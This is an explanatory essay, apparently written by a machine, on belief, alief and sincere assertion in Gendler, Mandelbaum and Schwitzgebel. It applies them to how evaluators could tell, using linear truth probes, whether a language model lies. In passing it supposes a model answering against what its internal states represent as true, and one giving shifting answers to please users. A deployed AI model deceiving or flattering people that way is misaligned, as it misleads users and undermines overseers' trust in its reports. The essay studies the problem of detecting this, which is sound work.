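# Alief, belief and the gap between what a language model represents as true and what it says

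## Belief, sincere assertion and reading a model's internal states

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has towards anything she takes to be true. Most of the time people say what they believe and act on it, so nobody needs to ask whether their words or their conduct reveal the belief. But sometimes a person sincerely says one thing while her reactions and choices suggest that she believes another. The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for the state she thought caused many of these cases.

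Language models can show a similar split. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". Researchers then record the model's internal activity as it processes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and feed the recording to a probe, a small classifier they have trained to tell true statements from false ones. If the probe labels the statement false, the model has asserted something that its internal activity seems to represent as false. Gendler was writing about people, so applying her idea to models is an analogy, but both cases raise the question of which state is the belief, and whether the model lied depends on the answer.

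### Three accounts of belief

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that the English phrase "I believe that" often signals faith or doubt. The philosophical term implies neither. In this sense, people believe that they have heads and that two and two make four, though they hardly ever think about it. Philosophers mostly agree on this but disagree about what kind of thing a belief is.

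On the representational account, a belief is a content stored in the mind that plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then tells his daughter when a video about molluscs comes on. The stored content caused his remark, but to count as a belief it must also be ready for use when he draws inferences or works out how to get something he wants. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this account.

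Dispositionalists care much less about what is stored. For them, believing that it is raining means having a pattern of tendencies, such as agreeing if someone says so, inferring that the washing will get wet, and feeling surprised on stepping out into sunshine. Early versions of this view counted only outward behaviour and struggled with people who hide their opinions, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong and kept quiet. Later versions also count private feelings and silent inner speech, so the Muscovite's unspoken disapproval is part of his believing. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare belief on this view to a personality trait, since no single inner state makes someone an extravert.

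Interpretationists, the best known of whom are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, explain belief from an observer's standpoint. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. The simplest way to make sense of this is to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having the belief is just showing a pattern of behavior that this attribution captures. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would then have beliefs too. He and Davidson also accept that two rival interpretations can fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about what the subject "really" believes.

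The three accounts call for different evidence about the Sydney answer. A representationalist would test whether the state that the probe detects affects what the model does, for instance when it has to say which city Australia's parliament sits in. A dispositionalist would look at all the model's answers and inferences about Australia, but would have trouble with the part of the pattern that consists of feelings. An interpretationist would ask which attribution, Sydney or Canberra, better predicts the model's later behavior, and would accept that neither might.

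### Assertion, lies and honest error

To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true. Philosophers dispute the details, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) records. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a speaker asserts a statement only if she thinks the circumstances justify her hearer in believing that she accepts it and that she wants him to see that she does. Charles Fried held that asserting a statement involves implicitly promising that it is true. On either account, jokes, ironic remarks and lines spoken on a stage are not assertions. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes what she asserts.

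These definitions assume that the speaker has beliefs and intentions, so applying them to a language model begs the question of whether it has any. When people say that a model "asserts" something, they have to mean only that it answers with a declarative sentence in a setting where a user would ordinarily take that sentence as a claim.

No definition of lying is universally accepted, but under the traditional one, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement itself need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. By bad luck the man is in the cemetery, and the guards catch him. Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. Conversely, a false statement can be an honest error.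 If George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction when it has none, he has not lied unless he believed his statement was false.

So the traditional definition of lying needs a belief that contradicts the words. A wrong answer about Australia, however confident, does not supply one. To call it a lie, someone would have to show that when the model answered, it was in a state that amounts to believing that Sydney is not the capital. (The definition is also about persons, and extending it to a model is a further step.)

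Several philosophers have objected to other parts of the definition, especially the intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat, knowing that the dean knows he did, because the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson thinks the student lies even though he does not expect the dean to believe him. Carson would also loosen the condition on belief, requiring only that the speaker not believe her statement. That may be reasonable for people, but a system with no beliefs at all would meet this condition with every sentence it produced. Only Carson's remaining requirement, that the speaker vouch for the truth of the statement, would then distinguish a liar from a device that gives false readings, such as a broken thermometer.

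Deception covers more than lying. In one example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied on the traditional definition, but she is trying to deceive John. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a passage in which the philosopher counts such misleading truths as deception, along with misleading actions and withheld information. He allows that deception can be inadvertent, but a deliberate deceiver must want someone to draw a false conclusion.

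Here, a *deception finding* is a conclusion by an evaluator, a regulator or a court that a system stated what it believed to be false in order to mislead. A lie is still a lie if nobody notices it, but a deception finding is someone else's judgement, based on the available evidence, and can be mistaken. It is also narrower than deception in Ellin's sense, because it excludes Mary's reply and all inadvertent deception.

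### Why asking the model is not enough

The obvious way to find out what someone believes is to ask. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn this into a measure. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. So one can put the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability that the model gives to every form of agreement ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), then do the same for every form of disagreement. Call the two sums as(p) and ds(p). The model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p, is then

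cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If agreement accounts for 60 per cent, disagreement for 20 per cent, and evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this" for the remaining 20 per cent, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Dividing by 0.8 keeps evasive answers from lowering the figure.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and that it fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Making sense of lying requires a way to identify the belief apart from the text the model produces, and they leave open whether there is one. If the Sydney model is lying, asking it again will probably produce the same lie, which is why there is interest in examining a model's internal states.

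### Activations and linear probes

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain to philosophers how a language model processes text. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector for "cat" carries information about that token only. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network refines the result. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They are temporary and specific to one text, whereas the model's weights, which are fixed by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

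A linear probe is about the simplest instrument that can read something off these numbers. To build one for truth, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, say "Paris is the capital of France" with the label 1 and "Paris is the capital of Japan" with the label 0. They run each statement through the model and save the activation vector, h, from a chosen layer, often at the final token. Then they fit a formula:

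p(true) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, and an input of −2 gives about 0.12, which the probe classifies as "false". Fitting adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate, which researchers call a truth direction.

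With thousands of entries in h, the formula can fit a modest set of statements by luck, so the researchers test it on statements held out from the fitting. If half of these are true, guessing would score 50 per cent. The test is harder when the held-out statements cover new subjects, because a probe that has only learned something about capital cities will fail.

The 0.12 is the probe's estimate of the label a person would attach to the statement, and it need not be the model's own degree of confidence. A probe that passes its test shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the label, but not that the model uses that information for anything. Hofweber and colleagues make the general point with tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it.

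The difference between carrying information and using it is easiest to see in a small model. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. This accuracy alone does not show that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might compute the board from them using rules it picked up during its own training. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that they encoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match, which is evidence that the model uses the information about the board.

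### Two ways to get a deception finding wrong

An evaluator who relies on a probe can mistake a model's confusion for lying. The probe may label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" false even though the information it found plays no part in producing the model's answer and the model has no belief that contradicts what it says. She can also mistake a lie for ignorance, because she probed the wrong layer or because she asked the model and it repeated the falsehood.

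After a false accusation of lying, developers may train a model to be honest when its real problem is factual error. If they instead falsely excuse a lie as a mistake, they may correct the fact and leave the deception unaddressed. Requiring stronger evidence of lying makes false accusations rarer but false excuses more common, and developers can't reduce both with a given set of instruments. Even a very accurate probe doesn't settle the matter, because the state it reads may not be a belief.

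### Whether language models have beliefs at all

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs to contradict, which is disputed. Murray Shanahan and other sceptics argue that it is hard to see a unified believer behind a model's answers when a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make the model behave very differently. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict text badly, so even an accurate picture of the world inside such a model would not consist of beliefs. They think further training can change this, because when human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for, though they concede that raters reward what the raters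 themselves believe is true. Most chatbots have had such training. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world, and cite Othello-GPT among much other evidence, but they hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for those inconclusive. Coding agents that make a plan and revise it when a test fails look like believers, but their goals come from the user's prompt and each session starts afresh.

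Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the beliefs might be stable while the answers vary, perhaps because the model aims to please whoever is asking. The shifting answers would then be evidence of lying. But the answers alone can't establish this second reply, because a system with no beliefs would also be expected to give shifting answers. Supporting it would require finding an internal marker that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and helps determine what the model says. Some researchers claim to have found a marker of truth, but others, including Levinstein, think their studies are flawed.

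## The glass walkway and the poison label: Gendler's case for alief

In people, a gap between words and reactions can be visible without any instrument. A glass walkway that opened at the Grand Canyon in March 2007 extends 70 feet from the rim, and visitors can see through its floor to a drop of thousands of feet. A New York Times reporter saw one woman clutch the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) asks how to describe the visitors who did reach the middle. They believed the glass would hold, or they would not have stepped onto it, yet they reacted as if they stood at a cliff edge. Gendler calls the state behind that reaction an alief, with roughly the content "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

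### Four signs of what someone believes

Several of Gendler's other cases come from the psychologist Paul Rozin. He and his colleagues gave people a square of chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog feces. People knew that only the shape differed, but they were very reluctant to eat the second. People in Rozin's studies also balked at eating soup from a brand-new bedpan and drinking juice in which someone had stirred a sterilized dead cockroach.

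Gendler also gives an example from her own life. She had flown to Baltimore for a meeting and left her wallet at home in New Haven, so she borrowed cash from a friend. While she was thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

Gendler thinks it is clear what the person believes in each case, because four kinds of evidence support the same answer. When asked, the visitor says without hesitation that the walkway is safe. She would bet money on it, and she concludes from her other beliefs that the glass will hold. Except for her trembling, her conduct also fits this belief, since she did walk out onto the glass.

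The four signs need ranking only when they disagree, as they might for the model that answers "Sydney". An evaluator could use Gendler's betting test to see which city the model chooses when a wrong answer is penalized.

### Four explanations that Gendler rejects

Gendler considers four ordinary reasons why behavior can depart from belief before she proposes a new mental state. One is deliberate deception, as when a card player with a winning hand acts gloomy to mislead the others. Rozin's subjects weren't trying to fool the experimenter, and nobody on the walkway was pretending to be afraid. Their reactions weren't under deliberate control, so Gendler doesn't count deliberate deception as a case of alief.

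The distinction matters for deception findings because the two patterns can look alike from outside. The card player's quickened pulse might reveal a belief he is hiding, whereas the walker has stated her belief, and anyone who took her quickened pulse for her real opinion would be wrong. If a model's activations conflict with its answer, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the model resembles the card player, the walker or neither.

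Neither the walker nor the person who balks at the fudge seems to be deceiving herself. Gendler's example of self-deception is a mother who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime but brings herself to represent the situation, to herself and others, as if he hadn't. Such a person resists saying what she believes, whereas the person who balks at the fudge readily says that it is ordinary fudge and hasn't worked to persuade herself otherwise.

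Someone who says it won't rain may still hesitate to leave her umbrella at home because she isn't sure. To show that uncertainty doesn't explain her own cases, Gendler uses the example of Charles, a filmgoer invented by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who shrieks when a green slime on the screen heads towards him. Charles doesn't leave the cinema relieved that the slime stayed on the screen, as he would if he had thought there was some small chance of an attack.

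The remaining possibility is that people forget what they believe, and the wallet case seems to fit this explanation best. Gendler replies that she was consciously thinking "I left my wallet in New Haven" while she was searching. A skeptic could doubt her memory of that absent-minded moment. The walkway is better evidence against forgetting, because a visitor who had really forgotten that the platform was safe would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.

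### What an alief is

When someone steps onto a wooden porch, the sight of solid boards activates the routines of ordinary walking, which match their intention to walk. When they step onto a glass walkway, the sight of the drop makes them anxious and readies their muscles for retreat. These responses compete with their intention to walk, and they hesitate. Gendler calls an alief that conflicts with belief "belief-discordant". She thinks people have aliefs on the porch too, but we don't need to mention those aliefs to explain what people do there.

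Gendler provisionally defines alief as a mental state with "associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral", meaning that the parts tend to become active together. The representational part stands for an object or situation, the affective part is a feeling, and the behavioral part is a readiness to move. On the walkway, these are the look of a cliff, fear and a readiness to step back. The alief includes only the readiness, not the step itself. It makes the visitor more likely to step back, but she may never do so.

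According to the rest of the definition, something in the subject's surroundings or thoughts activates the alief, whether or not she is aware of it. An alief can also be dispositional, meaning ready to be activated but not active now. Nearly everyone has a dispositional alief about vomit, which becomes active when they see rubber vomit.

*Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) gives a shorter definition, on which an alief is a tendency, either inborn or formed by habit, to react in a certain way to an "apparent stimulus". The word "apparent" matters because the visitor responds to the look of a drop, whatever she knows about the glass. A draft of *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) also claims that an alief activates behavior directly, whereas on the usual philosophical account a belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. For example, believing that there is beer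 in the fridge sends someone to the kitchen only if they want a beer.

Gendler would accept aliefs with no obvious feeling or readiness to move if they were similar enough to the central cases. But she also says that an alief occurs in the brain of a conscious subject, as a result of experiences that the subject or her ancestors had. Read strictly, this excludes language models. Anyone who speaks of a model's "alief" keeps only the idea of an associative state that can conflict with what the subject says.

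Gendler also wavers between two uses of the verb "alieve." Strictly, a person facing rubber vomit alieves a whole cluster: "Vomit! Disgusting! Stay away!" More loosely, we would naturally say she alieves that it is vomit. The loose use makes alief sound much more like belief, which causes problems later.

### The label that read "not sodium cyanide"

To believe or imagine something is to accept it, which means regarding it as true, either in earnest or in make-believe. Gendler argues that alief requires neither kind of acceptance, so she doesn't attribute the subjects' reluctance to imagining something nasty. Her main evidence is a pair of Rozin's experiments.

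In a 1986 study, people watched sugar go into two bottles, then put a "sugar" label on the bottle of their choice and a "sodium cyanide" label on the other. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle marked cyanide, though they knew this was foolish. An opponent of alief could still say that the participants were imagining poison in the bottle.

The 1990 follow-up makes that reply harder to defend. The experimenter opened a container of cane sugar and poured some into two empty brown bottles, telling the participants what she was doing. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". Participants again chose which label went on which bottle. The experimenter then half filled two cups with unsweetened red Kool-Aid and added half a spoonful of powder from each bottle to its own cup, using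 a new spoon each time. People were still reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not sodium cyanide" bottle, though somewhat less so than in the earlier study.

Gendler thinks the word "cyanide" on this label activated its usual associations even with "not" in front of it. If the label prompted people to imagine anything, it was the absence of cyanide. An opponent might say that they first imagined the poison and then negated it. Gendler finds this hard to believe, because people would then be acting on something that they no longer imagined and had consciously disbelieved all along.

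If so, alief depends on wording in a way that belief and imagination do not. A person may know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to exactly the same substances, and may be concentrating on that fact, but the two phrases can still activate very different aliefs. Gendler's term for this is "hyperopaque". She jokes that her fear of the number thirteen might respond to "13" but not to "7 + 6". (Some probes also have trouble with negated sentences, though perhaps for other reasons.)

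The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, however. Putting "not" in front of a skull and crossbones doesn't make the picture look harmless, so people may have been reacting to the picture. That would still support Gendler's claim that people can alieve something they don't accept, but it would be weaker evidence that a word can produce the reaction by itself.

### Why knowing better does not remove the reaction

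Someone who learns that a belief is false will normally give it up. She can still imagine that it is true, and there is nothing wrong with that. For Gendler, alief differs from both belief and imagination. The visitor's fear may survive everything she learns about the strength of the glass, but it is also a kind of defect, because her reactions don't match what she knows. She can't remove it by deciding to, but she might get used to the walkway by crossing it often, which would gradually replace the old associations with new ones.

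The philosopher H. H. Price had earlier described people who avoid walking under ladders without seriously believing that ladders bring bad luck. When such a man is about to miss his train, he walks under one without qualms. Price called this a half-belief, which a person throws off when circumstances change. Gendler replies with a case in which her child is in danger on the far side of a deep chasm and the only bridge is made of glass. She would cross, as certain of arriving safely as if the chasm were five feet deep, but she would still shudder. The high stakes reveal her belief but don't remove the alief.

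The shudder is a problem for philosophers who define belief entirely by its effects on action, because it starts to look like evidence that the person believes the walkway is dangerous. Gendler admits that these philosophers could get the right answers by counting only bets and high-stakes choices as evidence of belief, but she thinks their account would still leave out much of what moves people. She takes a similar view of implicit bias, holding that people who sincerely endorse equality believe in it, whatever their aliefs.

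### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) asks whether an alief's content is propositional or associative. A proposition, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", can be true or false and can serve as a premise in an argument, unlike an association between the ideas of cyanide and danger. Gendler allows for both kinds of content, and Mandelbaum argues that neither is adequate.

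If aliefs have propositional content, nothing in Gendler's definition seems to separate them from beliefs. Believing that a tiger is in one's bed also involves a representation, a feeling of fear and a readiness to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious, dispositional or activated by the surroundings. Mandelbaum cites research suggesting that every concept carries a slight emotional charge, though he grants that the evidence is still scant. If he is right, "alief" is only a new name for states that psychologists already recognize.

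Mandelbaum objects that if an alief is instead just a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", it can't explain why Rozin's subjects avoided that particular bottle and not the window or the experimenter's forehead. He calls this the problem of binding. The subjects must have been thinking something like "That is dangerous cyanide, avoid it", which is a proposition along with a command. Adding a mental picture of the bottle to the string would not help, he says, because the picture would only be one more item in it.

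This part of the argument seems too quick. A person pulls their hand back from a hot stove and not from the table beside it, without needing a sentence-like thought to guide the movement. A defender of alief could say that perception picks out the bottle in a similar way. Gendler allows the representational part of an alief to be non-propositional, and she isn't committed to treating it as a list of words.

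Mandelbaum's other argument is harder to answer. He imagines asking one of Rozin's subjects whether other people would drink from the bottle marked cyanide. She would probably say they would rather not. Her belief that both bottles contain sugar gives her no reason to expect this, so Mandelbaum thinks she must be reasoning from a state whose content is that one bottle contains poison. But she might be generalizing from her own reluctance or imagining herself in another person's place. Mandelbaum turns to a different case partly to avoid this objection.

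People will pay a lot for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but Newman and colleagues (2011) found that they will pay much less if they hear that it has since been laundered. People seem to combine the thought that the clothing contains some essence of the celebrity with what they know about washing, and conclude that the essence has washed out. Hardly anyone would claim to believe this about, say, a bandana worn by George Clooney. Pleasant and unpleasant associations don't seem to explain the result either, since washing has no unpleasant ones that could cancel the pleasant ones. Mandelbaum concludes that the state behind this behavior has propositional content, and he suspects that it is an ordinary belief, though an unconscious one that people didn't acquire by reasoning.

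On his view, people hold contradictory beliefs. The subject who sincerely says "That's sugar" also believes that the bottle contains cyanide, so Gendler can no longer simply say that the subject's words reveal what she believes. But the 1990 study is also a difficulty for his view, because it would be odd to acquire the belief that a bottle contains poison from a label that denies it, even by a process that involves no reasoning. Association explains the study's result more easily. Perhaps each side is partly right, and association produces these states, which then take part in inference.

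Mandelbaum allows that Gendler could answer his objection by finding an alief that has propositional content and persists despite evidence that would change a belief. But he warns that beliefs can also resist evidence. In some experiments, people became more confident in their view after reading equivocal evidence against it, and members of doomsday cults have held their beliefs more firmly after the predicted day passed.

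Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, also questions whether belief tracks the world better than automatic reactions do. She describes the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In Bechara and colleagues' original study, before players could report any difference between the decks, they sweated slightly when about to draw from the bad ones and began to avoid them. Other researchers replied that better questioning would have shown that the players knew more than Bechara's team had thought. Nagel also cites Olson and Fazio (2006), who hid pairings of Black faces with positive words and white faces with negative ones in a stream of other images. White participants no longer showed the usual automatic bias, and the effect lasted at least two days, but their answers to questionnaires about race did not change.

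Explicit opinions can also change for reasons other than evidence. In a classic experiment that Nagel describes, people who took one dollar to tell someone that a very dull task was fun later rated the task more highly than people who took twenty. They apparently adjusted their opinion to justify what they had said. Gawronski and Strack (2004) found that a small payment for expressing an unfamiliar view shifted explicit attitudes but not automatic ones. So Gendler can't distinguish alief from belief just by saying that evidence changes beliefs and leaves aliefs alone. Repeated exposure can also change an alief, though argument may do little to it.

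### One state or a bundle of three

The philosopher Andy Egan raised a simpler worry with Gendler, that there may be no such thing as alief, only a representation, a feeling and a readied movement that happen to occur together. Gendler answers that needing three terms to describe a state doesn't make it three states. She adds that one might even argue that the bundles come first. An infant may start with something like "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink", and separate beliefs and desires may develop out of these bundles. Her reply offers no direct evidence for this conjecture about development.

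Mandelbaum objects that in all of Gendler's examples, a single component is enough to explain each reaction. The fear explains why the visitor feels afraid, and the motor response explains her urge to move away. He wants an example of behavior that only all the components together can explain. Nagel adds that the components seem to act in order, with the sight of the drop causing anxiety, which then contributes to the hesitation. She doesn't think this makes alief useless, since Gendler accepts explanations in terms of the parts as well as the whole. Nagel thinks the concept is worth having if the parts are connected in an unusual way, and she singles out the claim that alief can produce action without desire.

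That claim makes animal behavior harder to explain. Gendler thinks that humans share alief with other animals, and Nagel suspects that her demanding account of belief leaves animals with nothing else. But an animal that knows where food is will act differently when it is hungry than when it is full. Gendler could say that hunger gives it a different alief, but then she needs many aliefs to explain what one belief and a changing desire would explain. Or she could let desires strengthen and weaken aliefs, which makes aliefs less distinctive.

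Other critics would explain each case separately, using belief, desire, imagination or perception as needed. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, sets out the main alternatives to positing a new kind of mental state. One is to accept that the person believes both a statement and its negation and is to that extent irrational. Another, which he traces to Egan and others, is to treat the mind as divided into fragments, each with its own set of beliefs.

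Thompson himself thinks philosophers should first make better use of the kinds of belief they already recognize. A person's considered judgment can conflict with an implicit belief she has held all along, and he doesn't find that conflict mysterious enough to require a new kind of mental state. But he describes implicit beliefs as ones a person can bring to mind and report when circumstances call for it. The visitor on the walkway has every reason to consider whether it is safe, yet she reports only that it frightens her, not that she believes it is dangerous.

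### The priming studies

Gendler also relied on a group of experiments that she says were central to convincing her. John Bargh and colleagues asked people to unscramble words into sentences, then find the experimenter, who was in the hallway talking to someone. Most people whose lists included rude words interrupted within ten minutes, compared with fewer than half of those given neutral words and almost none of those given polite ones. In another study, words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", apparently made people walk more slowly to the elevator. Lawrence Williams reported that people enjoyed an embarrassing story more after plotting two dots far apart than after plotting them close together.

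Gendler attributed all this to alief, and wrote that researchers had established the basic phenomenon "beyond any reasonable doubt in hundreds of published studies". Later replications cast doubt on that confidence. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study, using infrared sensors to time people, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. The same year, Harold Pashler and colleagues failed to reproduce two effects that Williams and Bargh had reported, in which plotting dots far apart changed people's estimates of calories and how close they felt to their families.

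The walkway, the fudge, the wallet and the poison labels don't depend on any of this. In those cases the cause is visible or easy to identify, and most of the reactions concern the thing that provokes them. The priming studies were supposed to show, more surprisingly, that a few stray words could influence people's behavior without their noticing. Without those studies, Gendler has much less support for her broader claim that alief guides most behavior from moment to moment, even when it agrees with belief.

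## The professor who denies racial differences and grades by them: five verdicts on what she believes

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that the visitor who trembles as she crosses the glass walkway believes it will hold her, because only a narrow range of her reactions conflicts with that belief. He is more interested in people whose conduct conflicts with their words across much of their lives. His main example is an invented philosophy professor named Juliet.

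Juliet is white and has studied the research on race and intelligence more closely than most people. She finds the case for equality convincing and has often defended it, sincerely and passionately. But on the first day of each term some students look brighter to her than others, and the black students are never among them. When a black student makes a good point, she is more surprised than she would be if a white or Asian student had made it, though her black students make good points just as often. Her bias affects her grading and the way she runs discussions. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this and try to make up for it by reading black students' comments generously, but she can't keep this up constantly, and her generosity sometimes turns into condescension.

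Philosophers have given five different answers about what someone like Juliet believes. Most were writing about similar cases, and Schwitzgebel extends their answers to her. The answers also bear on whether she is sincere, since sincerity is usually defined as believing what you assert. Schwitzgebel simply describes Juliet as sincere, so any answer on which she doesn't believe in equality conflicts with that definition.

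### She believes what she argues for

Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler hold the pro-judgment view. They place belief in the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and they attribute habits and automatic reactions to something else, which Gendler calls alief. So Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs, and she is sincere in the ordinary sense when she defends equality.

Zimmerman argues from the way we criticize people. If a man absent-mindedly carries his trash to where the basket used to be, nobody would call him ignorant or try to argue him out of a mistake, which suggests that he has no false belief about the basket. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed but still drives towards it the next two mornings. It would be fair to tell Ben that he had stupidly assumed the bridge was open. Juliet, likewise, deserves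 credit for weighing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

Gendler relies more on how opinions and reactions respond to evidence. Juliet formed her opinion by reading the research and would presumably change it if the research changed, whereas her biased reactions persist whatever she reads. Schwitzgebel doubts both claims. Habits can respond quickly to facts, since when he starts parking in a new lot, he may begin walking in a new direction after work without thinking about it. He also imagines that Juliet's opinion is tied to her liberal politics, and he thinks many liberals would be very slow to give up that opinion even if good evidence against it began to appear.

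Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, gives a general argument against tying belief to speech. A baseball fielder can't say where the ball will land, but he runs to the right place, so his movements respond to visual evidence that his words don't reflect. A teenager dismisses his family's advice about the job market, though he would accept the same advice from his friends. In a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts who had to analyze their reasons before predicting a game's result were less accurate than those who didn't. Shook and Fazio (2008) found that bias declined over time in white students whose roommate was black, so bias can respond to experience too. Marley-Payne concludes that the states behind speech and those behind other behavior both respond to evidence imperfectly, and he would count as a belief any sufficiently sophisticated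 state that guides action.

These examples don't show that the two states respond equally well to evidence. Schwitzgebel agrees with Marley-Payne's conclusion, but in a published comment on the paper he admits that Gendler and Zimmerman could still argue that reflective thought responds substantially better. They would then have to say how much better, and a difference of degree would be an awkward basis for their claim that Juliet's biased state isn't a belief at all.

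Schwitzgebel also has a moral worry. If people believe whatever they sincerely judge, a professor who has reached the right opinion about race can regard herself as free of racist beliefs, and he calls this view of ourselves "noxiously comfortable". Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have suggested that biased people are more willing to change if someone first grants that their beliefs are good. Schwitzgebel thinks this is probably true of people's immediate reactions, but he doesn't want to coddle them. Marley-Payne adds that the victims of bias matter too, and that they may find it easier to organize against discriminatory beliefs than against unfortunate reactions. These are all reasons to use the word "belief" one way or another, but they aren't evidence about how Juliet's mind works.

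### She believes what her conduct shows

David Hunter defends the anti-judgment view of at least some such cases. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if it were true. He compares people like Juliet to a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. On his account, Juliet would have an "alienated" belief that black people are less intelligent, even though she judges this to be false.

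Schwitzgebel is drawn to this view, and says that if he had to choose, he would ascribe the racist belief to Juliet rather than the egalitarian one. If a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend can fairly answer that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Knowing what she says in debates won't help the student much.

But sincerity is usually defined as saying what you believe, so the anti-judgment view makes Juliet insincere every time she defends equality, even though she is hiding nothing. Someone who holds this view would do better to change the definition. Schwitzgebel mentions one on which a speaker is sincere if she judges that what she says is true. A judgment here is the conscious act of concluding something at a particular moment, whereas a belief lasts while its owner is asleep or thinking about something else. Juliet could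 then be sincere without believing what she says.

Hunter's view also seems to treat her egalitarianism as mere talk. But the philosopher Keith Frankish, in another comment on Marley-Payne's paper, points out that Juliet might campaign for rules that ensure fair grading and then willingly follow them. Her bias can also affect what she says, as when she remarks that some student isn't very bright. So both her egalitarianism and her bias can influence what she says and does.

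Schwitzgebel also argues that rejecting a belief as false already undermines it. Someone who sincerely judges that the races are equal is, at least in that respect, not treating the world as if they were unequal. Hunter could answer that a smoker's craving may be just as strong when she disapproves of it. But the cases differ, because a smoker can fully have a craving she disapproves of, while being ready to judge that something is true is ordinarily part of believing it.

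### Her belief changes with the setting

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases the person's degree of belief depends heavily on context. Juliet would be confident of equality in a public debate, but much less confident, or not at all, when she looks around a new class. She would be sincere in the debate because she believes what she is saying at that moment. If she said the same thing while looking at her students, she might not be sincere.

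Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. People keep their beliefs when they think about other things, so she should have some general attitude even then. He also imagines her grading a black student's essay in defense of racial equality, agreeing with its conclusion but giving it a lower mark than it deserves. She is judging the races equal while reacting as if they weren't, so it doesn't help to say that she alternates between the two.

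Marley-Payne's own theory, that people believe things relative to tasks, may save part of the idea. Juliet could then believe in equality for the purposes of argument but not for the purposes of assessing students, and both would be true of her all the time, whatever she is doing. But it is hard to say what counts as one task, since grading an essay on equality seems to involve both arguing and assessing.

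### She believes both

Brie Gertler seems to hold that Juliet believes that the races are intellectually equal and also believes that they aren't. Juliet would then be sincere on the usual definition, since she believes what she says, but she would also believe that it is false. (Whether a speaker in that position could be lying is a further question.)

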